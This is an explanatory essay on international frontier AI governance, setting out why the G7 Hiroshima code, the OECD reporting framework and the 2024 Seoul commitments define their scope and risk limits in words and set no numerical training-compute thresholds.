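# Why the G7, OECD and Seoul commitments on frontier AI set no numerical compute thresholds

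## What is a compute threshold, and which agreements left it out?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which the model or its developer faces a duty or closer scrutiny. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, had set one ten times higher. In the same years, governments and companies agreed several international texts on the most capable general-purpose systems, often called frontier AI. The two best known, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, contain no compute threshold.

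### Counting operations

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication.

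People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running for a week therefore performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the model's training compute.

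That is an estimate from hardware. A developer can also estimate from the design of the model, and can do so before switching on a single chip. The European Commission (2025) covers both approaches in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. For large language models the design-based estimate comes down to a one-line approximation that engineers use all the time:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4.

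Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 x (4 x 10^11) x (1.5 x 10^13) = 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP

This would take about 190,000 chip-weeks on A100 chips at full speed, or more than four months on 10,000 chips. Real runs take longer because chips fall well short of their rated speed. Heim and Koessler put the computing bill for a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. At that rate, the run described here would cost around $25 million for computing alone.

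The result lies between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26. The model's developer would have extra duties under the EU's rules, but the American order's reporting rule would not have applied. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest training runs would go from the European threshold to the American one in about twenty months.

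*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for which computation to include in such a calculation. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data and to improve the model between pre-training and release, for example by fine-tuning. Under the EU's method, the 3.6 x 10^25 in the example is therefore a minimum.

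### Compute, capability and risk

Compute is only one thing a threshold can measure. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a predefined point above which further safeguards become necessary, and they sort thresholds by what they measure.

A compute threshold measures what went into the model. The EU's 10^25 is the standard example.

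A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes one possible threshold, which a model would meet if it could meaningfully help a non-state group develop or produce chemical or biological weapons. A developer can test for this ability, for instance by comparing how far people get on a related task with and without the model's help.

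A risk threshold measures expected harm by its likelihood and severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. X and Y are placeholders, and someone else would have to set their values.

Usage varies more than these definitions suggest. Schuett and colleagues use "capability threshold" to mean a capability together with the safeguards that would make it tolerable, but note that others mean the capability alone. They reserve "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and acknowledge that this term has no agreed definition either.

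Compute is easier to measure than capability or risk. A developer can calculate it in advance from two numbers in the plan for a training run. Testing a capability requires a working model and a good test. Estimating risk requires both, plus a judgment about who would misuse the system, how often, and against what defences. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for harm, but recommend using it for one particular purpose.

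### Who is covered, and what is unacceptable

A compute threshold is for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Deciding which models are too dangerous to release is a separate task, and much of the confusion about thresholds comes from conflating the two.

A *scope threshold* determines who or what a rule covers. Heim and Koessler give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. Reaching 45 million users triggers the assessment but doesn't mean that a platform is harmful.

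An acceptability threshold sets how much risk is too much. The template about cybercriminals is an example. If a system would raise the likelihood described in the template above the limit, the developer must either add safeguards until it no longer does or withhold the system.

The compute figures in the EU's law and the former American order determine which models the rules cover. Under the EU's law, a company whose model passes 10^25 operations may still sell it, but must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Heim and Koessler call this use of compute an "initial filter" and argue that compute should be used for little else. They propose that regulators first use a compute threshold to find the models worth examining, then use capability thresholds to determine which safeguards those models need.

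Expert opinion divides over the same distinction. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 specialists, most of them invited through the expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation. Respondents widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They were most divided on whether to define any thresholds by compute at all. Respondents from outside the private sector tended to agree with using compute to pick out systems for further scrutiny (an average of 0.79 on a scale from -2 to 2), while those from companies tended slightly to disagree (-0.17). Only about a fifth of respondents came from companies, so the second average is based on few people, but it suggests that even this limited use of compute may have been controversial in industry.

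A text can contain a scope threshold without an acceptability threshold, or the reverse, and drafters can express either in words rather than numbers. The international texts define their scope in words. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems". The companies that signed up in Seoul applied their commitments to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

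The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model can check it against the EU's threshold with simple arithmetic. To know whether the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments apply, the developer has to compare the model with everything else on the market, and the answer can change when a competitor releases something better.

The agreements omit a compute threshold in two places: the passages about unacceptable risk and the definitions of who is covered. These omissions need separate explanations. If compute is a poor guide to danger, that would explain the first omission but not the second, because the EU and the United States used compute to define who is covered despite the same flaw.

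### The joint texts

The texts came from the G7, the OECD and a series of AI summits. The G7 is an informal group of large advanced democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part). Its presidency rotates yearly, and it has no power to make law. During Japan's presidency in 2023, it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the code of conduct. The Paris-based OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) collects comparable information from countries and companies, develops policy standards, and runs the questionnaire through which organisations report how they apply the G7's code. Governments host the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and moved to Seoul in May 2024 and to France in February 2025.

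| Date | Text | Who issued it | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems | Voluntary |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) | 16 companies at first, announced by the UK and South Korea | The signatory companies themselves | Voluntary |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | The governments themselves, with other parties encouraged to act | Voluntary; a statement of intent |
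| 7 February 2025 | Reporting framework, version 1 | OECD | Organisations developing advanced AI systems | Voluntary |
| 28 May 2026 | Reporting framework, version 2.0 | OECD | Model developers, application developers and deployers, with a focus on smaller firms | Voluntary |

A missing compute figure means something slightly different in each text, because the texts are of different kinds. The Hiroshima code is guidance from governments to developers. The Seoul commitments are promises that companies made about their own conduct, and the ministerial statement, issued a day later, records what governments planned to do themselves. The OECD (2025) presented the reporting framework as a way to monitor, through comparable public reports, how organisations apply the G7's code, and the framework sets no standards of conduct of its own. In a questionnaire, for example, the equivalent of a threshold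 might be just a question about how much compute an organisation uses. The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains no such question. With version 2.0, the OECD (2026) extended the framework to organisations that only build on or use other people's models, many of which will never come near 10^25 operations.

### What an omission can mean

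A document may lack a numerical threshold for at least three reasons. The drafters may never have considered one, may have discussed one and rejected it, or may have intended to leave the choice to national legislators, companies or a later meeting.

The dates make it hard to believe that everyone involved was unaware of compute thresholds. President Biden issued the executive order with its threshold of 10^26 operations on 30 October 2023, the same day that the G7, which includes the United States, issued the Hiroshima code. Part of the American government therefore had a figure available, but it is unclear whether any American official proposed it to the other six members.

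The OECD's case is similar. In a public consultation between July and October 2024, it asked how far thresholds based on computing power were appropriate for managing the risks of advanced AI. Four months after the consultation closed, it launched the questionnaire for its reporting framework, which had no question about compute. The OECD clearly knew of compute thresholds by then, but the consultation dealt with thresholds in general, and the dates don't show that anyone considered a compute question for the framework and rejected it.

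The wording gives some support to the idea that the drafters left the number to others. The G7 accepted in its code that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions it lists. In Seoul, the companies agreed to set their own thresholds, which could take into account model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts and "other relevant risk factors". Compute is not on the list, but the last phrase leaves room for it. One would expect wording like this if the parties had agreed from the start to delegate the choice, but also if they had argued over a number without agreeing and settled on language that everybody could sign.

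The texts may lack thresholds for different reasons. The G7 might have left compute to national law, the companies in Seoul might have preferred to avoid a threshold, and the OECD might have built its questions around a code that contained no figure. Choosing between these possibilities takes evidence beyond the final wording: drafts, participants' accounts, and what the same governments and companies did when they wrote their own thresholds.

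## How do the G7 code and the OECD reporting framework handle thresholds?

The G7's Hiroshima code lists eleven actions but sets no numerical thresholds. It uses words such as "most advanced", "significant", "unreasonable" and "appropriate" instead. Some of these words help determine who should follow the code, and others how much a developer should do. The OECD later had to turn them into questions that a company could answer.

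### Who the code covers

The G7 wrote the code for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (general models that developers adapt to many tasks) and generative systems. The Hiroshima AI Process did not define the phrase, and the code gives no reference date, benchmark score, list of models or amount of compute. A company that wants to know whether the code covers its model has to decide for itself how many systems can be among the most advanced at once.

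After its opening sentence, the code also shortens "most advanced AI systems" to "advanced AI systems", and it uses the shorter phrase in all eleven actions. Strictly, this still means the most advanced systems. But almost any company working with generative AI would call its product advanced, and someone who reads only the action on security or watermarking will find nothing there to contradict that. The G7 also invited universities, civil society groups and public bodies to endorse the code, and few of those train models near the frontier.

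The G7 could have defined the models its code covered more precisely, without counting operations, by comparing them with named models. In July 2023, three months before the G7 issued its code, the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading American AI companies that took this approach. A developer can at least test its own model against a named one. But such a list soon becomes outdated, and within a couple of years a comparison with the best models of mid-2023 would cover a large part of the market.

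The American text may have been a basis for the G7's, since both are voluntary and both identify the most capable models in relative terms. These similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, though, and the G7 did not adopt the American text's most distinctive feature, naming specific models. It may have avoided doing so because seven governments and the EU would have had to name particular companies' products, most of them American, in a diplomatic document.

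### How much a developer should do

The G7 asks organisations to carry out the eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". This clause largely takes the place of a compute threshold. A threshold imposes all of its extra duties on developers above it and none on those below, whereas the G7 expects developers to do more as the risks increase. For example, a company about to release a model that finds unknown flaws in software should test more and guard its model better than one about to release a model that writes advertising copy, regardless of which model used more compute.

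Because the G7 code sets no numerical cut-off, nobody has to defend one, and a small but dangerous model isn't exempt because it took little compute to train. But the code also doesn't specify how high a risk must be before a particular test is needed, and it leaves the first assessment of risk to the developer. A company that rates its own risks as low is therefore expected to do less.

The G7 is firmer about what developers should never do. It says it is "not acceptable" to develop or deploy systems in ways that help terrorists or criminals, erode democratic values, do serious harm to particular people or groups, or create "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It adds in the first action that testing and safeguards should ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks".

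"Substantial" and "unreasonable" both express a threshold for acceptable risk in words, but they may not express the same one. "Substantial" describes the size of a risk, while "unreasonable" normally implies weighing the risk against something else, such as the system's benefits or the cost of making it safer. A powerful cybersecurity model might carry a substantial risk that its developer considers reasonable because defenders gain more than attackers, and a careful lawyer could argue either way about whether releasing it would breach the code.

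The first action also contains a list of seven kinds of risk that deserve attention in testing:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, including for non-state actors
- offensive cyber capabilities, with an acknowledgement that the same abilities can serve defence
- risks to health and safety, for instance from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
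- models that copy themselves or train other models
- societal risks such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- an event that sets off a chain reaction

Several of these could be developed into capability thresholds. The entry on weapons, for example, covers ways AI systems can "lower barriers to entry". To turn this into a threshold, someone would have to decide whose barriers count (a novice's or a trained chemist's), how far the model must lower them, and which test would show it. The G7 told developers which risks to examine but left these decisions to them.

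The last entry comes closest to stating a magnitude. It describes a chain reaction with considerable negative effects that "could affect up to an entire city", or an entire field of activity or community. A risk threshold needs a severity and a likelihood, and this entry appears to give only the severity. The words "up to" also make the city an upper limit, so the entry, read literally, covers an event that affects one street.

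Some duties depend on events. Developers should test at several checkpoints, especially before putting a system on the market, and should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases". A release is easy to observe without estimating compute or danger. But here too the hard cases depend on an adjective, because companies update their models constantly and the G7 didn't define which updates are significant.

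### What the G7 left for later

The G7 calls the code a "living document" and promises to review and update it as necessary, so it could add a numerical threshold later without renegotiating the rest. It also asks organisations to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

The G7 code's passage about "more enduring" approaches is better evidence for delegation than the clause that lets jurisdictions implement the actions in their own ways. That clause could also appear in a final text. The "more enduring" passage makes the code provisional and specifies who is to write the detail, and a threshold is the sort of detail that drafters leave to a regulation. When the G7 issued the code in October 2023, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the United States issued its executive order the same day.

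That sentence falls well short of an agreement that each government would choose its own compute figure. It would have suited a government planning a binding threshold as well as one with no intention of legislating on AI. But a G7 member can set a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26, or set none, and remain consistent with the whole code.

### From a code to a questionnaire

The G7 also committed in the code to proposing monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others. The work began under Italy's presidency in 2024. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's digital working group called on the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code, in line with a declaration ministers made in Trento on 15 March. The OECD helped draft a questionnaire, with advice from experts in business, academia, civil society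 and research.

The OECD then tested the draft reporting framework with twenty organisations from ten countries between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Five of the countries (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland) are outside the G7, and no organisation from France or Italy took part. The participants included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, academic bodies and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing, so many of the first testers would never train a frontier model.

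The G7 saw the results on 18 September. It planned to spend the rest of the year comparing the draft with existing reporting schemes and shortening it "while maintaining alignment with the Code of Conduct". The G7 agreed on the questionnaire at the end of 2024, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, a guide for organisations preparing reports by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026).

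The OECD's consultation on thresholds overlapped with the pilot, and the two projects shared staff. Schuett and five colleagues wrote up the consultation. Three of the six worked at the OECD, and one of those three, Karine Perset, later co-wrote the OECD's analysis of the companies' reports.

The simplest explanation for why version 1 has no compute question is the OECD's mandate. The G7 had asked it to monitor a code that contained no figure. Asking about compute would have meant assessing organisations on something they had never committed to do or even disclose, and the G7 had required any changes to align with the code.

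The resulting form has 39 questions, most of them free-text, in seven sections. In question 1a, the OECD asks how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". The word "unreasonable" comes from the code's first action. The G7 had not defined it, and the OECD left the definition to respondents.

The OECD doesn't ask for a threshold anywhere in version 1, though two questions come close. In 1c, organisations describe how they test a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which implies some kind of pass mark, but they aren't asked what it is. In 1e, they state whether they use quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and with what caveats. That question shares a box with two others, on channels for reporting flaws and rewards for people who report them. A developer could answer all of these honestly and at length without revealing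 the point at which it would hold back a model. The OECD also doesn't ask which of the developer's models the answers concern, or why the developer considers them advanced.

### Version 2.0 and the word "threshold"

The second version of the form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, appeared in May 2026 and mentions thresholds in its first question. Respondents can tick a box if they define extra safety measures for "specific dangerous capability thresholds", with weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy given as examples. Question 1A, which is compulsory, addresses the gap in version 1 by requiring respondents to explain how they define the thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, may count as "unreasonable".

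| | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of answer | Mostly open text | Tick boxes combined with open text |
| Unreasonable risk | How do you define or classify it? | At what thresholds do severe risks reach it? |
| Types of threshold given as examples | None | Capability and severity of harm |
| Organisations without thresholds | No separate instruction | May describe policies, criteria or decision processes |
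| Numerical size bands | None | Number of employees (optional) |
| Amount of training compute | No question | No question |

A footnote to 1A gives two examples of thresholds. One is based on capability, and the OECD cites the Seoul commitments for it. The other is based on the severity of harm (its impact, scale and reversibility). The OECD cites two general risk management guides for this one, one from the American standards agency NIST and the other from the International Organization for Standardization.

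The OECD says that the form of a threshold may depend on an organisation's role, which makes sense. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool didn't train the underlying model and may be unable to test whether that model could help someone build a weapon, but it can still decide what kind of harm to patients would make it switch the tool off. The model's developer can test what the model does but can't foresee every ward where people will use it.

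Organisations without formal thresholds may describe their policies, decision criteria or governance processes for severe risks. This is a sensible allowance for small companies, but the OECD hasn't restricted it to them. A frontier developer can therefore meet the requirement to answer question 1A without setting formal thresholds, by explaining which committee meets before a release.

It is understandable that question 1A doesn't mention compute. The question is about when a risk becomes unreasonable, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues widely agreed that compute alone can't determine this. The examples in the footnote aren't exhaustive, so an organisation that used compute in some way could still report it.

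Version 2.0 of the OECD form begins by asking what kind of organisation the respondent is, which is where one would expect a question about compute. It asks whether the organisation develops models, builds applications or puts systems into use, then offers four size bands: fewer than 10 employees, 10 to 49, 50 to 249, and 250 or more. These numerical cut-offs sort organisations by headcount, so a 60-person laboratory with a very large training budget falls into the same band as a 60-person firm that has never trained a model.

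Compute hardly appears in the rest of the document. In question 11.B, respondents can tick a box for restricting physical access to servers and GPUs, the chips commonly used for AI. Question 29 lists "computational efficiency", alongside energy use, as an example of an environmental consideration. Only one question in the form is marked solely for model developers. It concerns the sources of training data, and a question about the amount of computation would have fitted naturally beside it.

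Alignment with the code can't fully explain the missing compute threshold this time, because the OECD was willing to add material from outside the code to the questionnaire. The additions include capability thresholds and questions about AI agents, which act with some autonomy. The OECD also took two items from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, another voluntary text, one on publishing statistics about how people use AI and one on testing models in less common languages.

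Effort is not much of an obstacle either. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimated that the form would take three to four hours to complete, and a developer that has just finished a training run can calculate the compute in minutes. The final version also includes an optional question about the estimated staff time and annual expense of compliance.

Confidentiality is a more plausible reason for the OECD not to ask about training compute. The OECD publishes every response in full under the respondent's name, and forbids respondents to include confidential or proprietary information. Developers often keep the size of their models and training runs secret because competitors can learn from both, so a request for a FLOP figure would probably have drawn many refusals. Confidentiality does not fully explain the omission, though, because the OECD could have offered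 bands, as it does for employee numbers. Saying whether a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations reveals much less than an exact figure. But the OECD would then have had to choose where the bands begin, which would have put a compute figure into a G7 instrument.

### A framework that wants more participants

The OECD, by contrast, hoped version 2.0 would bring in smaller firms. When it announced the new version, it said more than 50 companies had already pledged to complete it. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put the figure at 57, and said the aim of replacing open questions with tick boxes was wider participation.

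The widening had begun earlier, since the 20 organisations in the first round included Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which is unlikely to be developing the most advanced AI systems. In 2025, during Canada's G7 presidency, its government produced a toolkit that applies the code to small and medium-sized businesses that adopt AI. According to the Japanese ministry, the toolkit highlights the actions that these firms find hardest to carry out, including identifying and reducing risks before a system goes into use. Its advice is to choose reliable suppliers, consult recognised standards and watch for incidents. A firm that follows this advice is complying with parts of a code written for developers of advanced AI.

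In a binding law, a compute threshold exempts most companies from duties that make sense only for a few, so smaller developers have good reason to want one. The OECD framework is voluntary, so a company that finds the form a burden can choose not to fill it in. A threshold would only exclude willing participants, and the OECD wants more of them. Setting it at 10^25 operations would probably have excluded most of the organisations that reported in 2025.

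So the case for limiting this framework to organisations above a compute threshold is weak. There is a much stronger case for asking participants how much compute they use, especially as smaller firms join. Readers looking for information about severe risks first have to find the few organisations whose models could plausibly create them. The tick box for model developers doesn't help, because it covers both a company with a small language model for one region and the largest US laboratories, and readers have to tell them apart from memory.

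### What the first reports contained

Twenty organisations had reported by June 2025, and *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed their submissions that September. (The OECD's page for version 2.0 gives the number analysed as 25, but the other five reports date from October to December.) The respondents included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology and telecommunications companies. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were absent.

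The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a post on its policy website, summarizes the results. Developers of highly capable models reported capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks, meaning those that could affect society broadly, and had more advanced evaluation methods. Other respondents looked mainly at the risks of particular applications.

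The Japanese guide describes the answers to question 1a in more detail. Some organisations rank risks by likelihood and impact, for example as prohibited, high, medium or low. Others sort them by subject, such as privacy or false information. Many set thresholds between their risk levels, some using their own scorecards and others using laws and published guidelines. One classification in the guide has the categories "unreasonable" and "foreseeable", which overlap because a risk can easily be both.

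Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives no threshold or classification in its answer to question 1a. The answer is a single sentence directing the reader to the "Risk Identification" part of the company's Transparency Hub, a section of its website. Most of the report's other answers on risk do the same. The report mentions Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for severe risks, but in the governance section.

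Anthropic had a fair reason to answer this way, since it had already published the material and copying it into a form would create a second version to keep up to date. But such answers are nearly useless for comparing companies, because the reader has to leave the report, find the right page and work out which passage answers the question. The company can also revise its website at any time, so the April 2025 report may now lead to text written after that date.

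Even full answers would be hard to compare. Suppose a telecommunications company scores each AI project from 1 to 5 on both impact and likelihood, multiplies the two scores, and sends anything above 12 to a senior committee. Suppose a model developer adds safeguards once its model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Both can truthfully report that they have a threshold, but there is no way to convert a score of 12 into an amount of help with a weapon. Another company's 12 may also rest on different ideas of what counts as a severe impact.

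References to legislation give the answers some common ground. Hersey (2025), reporting on the OECD's analysis in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found that submissions varied widely, partly because the form was so unstructured, but that they also emphasized EU law as a guide for companies' governance. This emphasis does not imply that companies also adopted the EU's compute threshold. The categories that the Japanese guide associates with the AI Act are its four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal, which depend largely on what a system is used for. The figure of 10^25 belongs to the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models, so a company can adopt all four levels without calculating its training compute.

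The OECD acknowledges in its post that comparability is "sometimes limited", and connects this with the framework's broad definition of advanced AI, which admitted both frontier developers and small teams. For thresholds, "sometimes limited" understates the problem. Readers can tell from the first round that some organisations have thresholds and roughly what kind they are, but not which developer's threshold is stricter. A government would need to know that before relying on thresholds that companies choose for themselves.

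The OECD does not review or verify submissions before it publishes them. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could punish honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. But without verification or ranking, companies are under little pressure to state thresholds precisely.

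Version 2.0 should improve the reporting somewhat. The OECD can now count how many organisations tick the box for capability thresholds, and question 1A at least shows when a developer has nothing to enter. Participants had asked for structured answers and separate tracks for different roles, and version 2.0 provides much of this. The Japanese guide may also make answers more alike, though perhaps only in style, because it offers new respondents the first round's scorecards and legal references as models.

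A large group of new reports is dated 2 October 2026, including ones from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and again from Fayston Preparatory School. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, submissions that arrived by 1 September will feed into its next analytical review. The reviewers will have the respondents' roles and, where respondents chose to give it, their number of employees, but they will need another source to learn which respondents have trained a model above 10^25 operations.

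## What did the Seoul commitments ask companies to decide?

Each company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul promised to set its own thresholds for how much severe risk it would accept, and to hold back any model it couldn't keep within them. It also promised to publish its approach in a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, traces the commitments to similar frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Koessler and colleagues noted in June 2024 that all three companies had defined their thresholds by what a model can do.

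### The signatories

Four companies had joined the original 16 by 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

| Country | Original signatories | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
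| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Most Chinese developers did not join the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek still has not. But according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), 17 Chinese developers made a separate set of voluntary commitments, including one to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

### Commitments I to V

Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Compute would be useful for an assessment before training, when there is no model to test, but companies may choose their own method.

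Companies' main decision, under commitment II, is where to set the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They then check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. The signatories did not agree on what "severe" or "intolerable" meant. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) found no common definition or scale and wrote their own definition, which includes large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Existing company frameworks concentrated on the misuse of advanced capabilities. Either approach would satisfy commitment II, so companies decide which harms count as well as how much risk is intolerable.

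Other industries put numbers on intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. An AI company could have set a similar limit under commitment II, but it would have struggled to show that it was meeting that limit because estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable.

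Commitment III requires companies to explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds. Its examples are changing how a system behaves and protecting the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run).

Commitment IV concerns what a company does when a model reaches a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for arrangements that require a set response once a model reaches a set capability. Suppose a company finds that its model crosses its threshold by giving novices real help towards a biological weapon. The company adds filters, restricts access and tests again. It may go ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep it there, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at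 all".

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this pledge as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. The pledge is strongly worded and makes no exception for a company whose competitors are pressing ahead. But each company chooses its own threshold, estimates the risk and judges the safeguards, and it may later revise the threshold if it explains why. A company eager to release a model therefore has many chances to make these decisions in its own favor before the pledge applies.

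The commitments also use "threshold" in two slightly different ways. In commitment II, a threshold is a point at which a model would be too risky without safeguards. In commitments III and IV, it is a limit that risk must stay below once safeguards are in place. A risk threshold can serve both purposes because safeguards reduce risk. A capability threshold is poorly suited to the second, because a filter may stop users from getting help with a weapon while the underlying model can still give it.

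Compute is even less suited to the second use, because a developer can't reduce the number of operations used to train a model after training it. A company could use compute as a trigger under commitment II, for instance by treating any model above 10^26 operations as intolerably risky until certain safeguards are in place. But it would need another measure to decide whether those safeguards were good enough.

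In Commitment V, the companies promise to keep improving all of this work, including how they define thresholds, and to take account of emerging best practice, international standards and science. If a standards body recommended a compute threshold, the companies would have to consider it but could decide not to use it.

### What a company may base a threshold on

The footnote that lists possible bases for a threshold belongs to commitment II. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the text with its footnotes in place and shows this one attached to the word "thresholds" in that commitment's paragraph. The footnote therefore concerns the limit of acceptable risk, not which models the commitments cover.

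The listed factors range from model capabilities to deployment contexts, and companies may use one or combine several. Compute could qualify only as one of the "other relevant risk factors", and whether it does is debatable. Koessler and colleagues accept compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk because more compute has generally produced more capable models, which can do more harm. A strict reader could object that a proxy only indicates risk, whereas a model's capabilities and the people with access to it contribute to the harm. But nobody is responsible for settling the question, so a company that wanted a compute threshold could have set one.

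The signatories also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A compute threshold meets this requirement more easily than anything on the list. Thresholds that describe harm meet it less easily, even when they include numbers. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this definition only partial credit, partly because OpenAI doesn't specify how many thousands.

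It is also unclear who should be able to make the assessment. The threshold can depend on confidential tests if a company's own staff are enough, but outsiders would need the company to publish far more detail. Commitment VIII suggests that self-assessment is acceptable, because companies need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether they are following their frameworks.

### A frontier that moves

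Each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, but all of them use the same definition of frontier AI to determine which models are covered. That definition compares a model with the most advanced ones.

Governments had used a broader definition six months earlier. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) compared systems with "today's most advanced models" and also included some specialised systems with harmful capabilities. The Seoul definition dropped the specialised systems and the word "today's". Koessler and colleagues inferred from the missing word that the frontier moves as models improve, and gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier systems in mid-2024.

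In May 2024, for example, the commitments covered GPT-4. As of October 2026, several generations of models have overtaken it. Read literally, the definition no longer covers a new model with GPT-4's abilities, so a signatory could release one without assessing it against any threshold, even though it could do everything GPT-4 could do in 2024.

This probably matters little for GPT-4 itself, since anyone looking for help with a cyberattack in 2026 would choose a better model. It would matter more for a model that needed strong safeguards when it was new. Suppose a leading model can give real help with a biological weapon, and two years later a signatory trains a much cheaper model that is just as helpful. If the leading models are far more capable by then, the relative definition would exclude the cheaper model from the commitments, even though its help would be as dangerous as before unless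 society's defences had improved.

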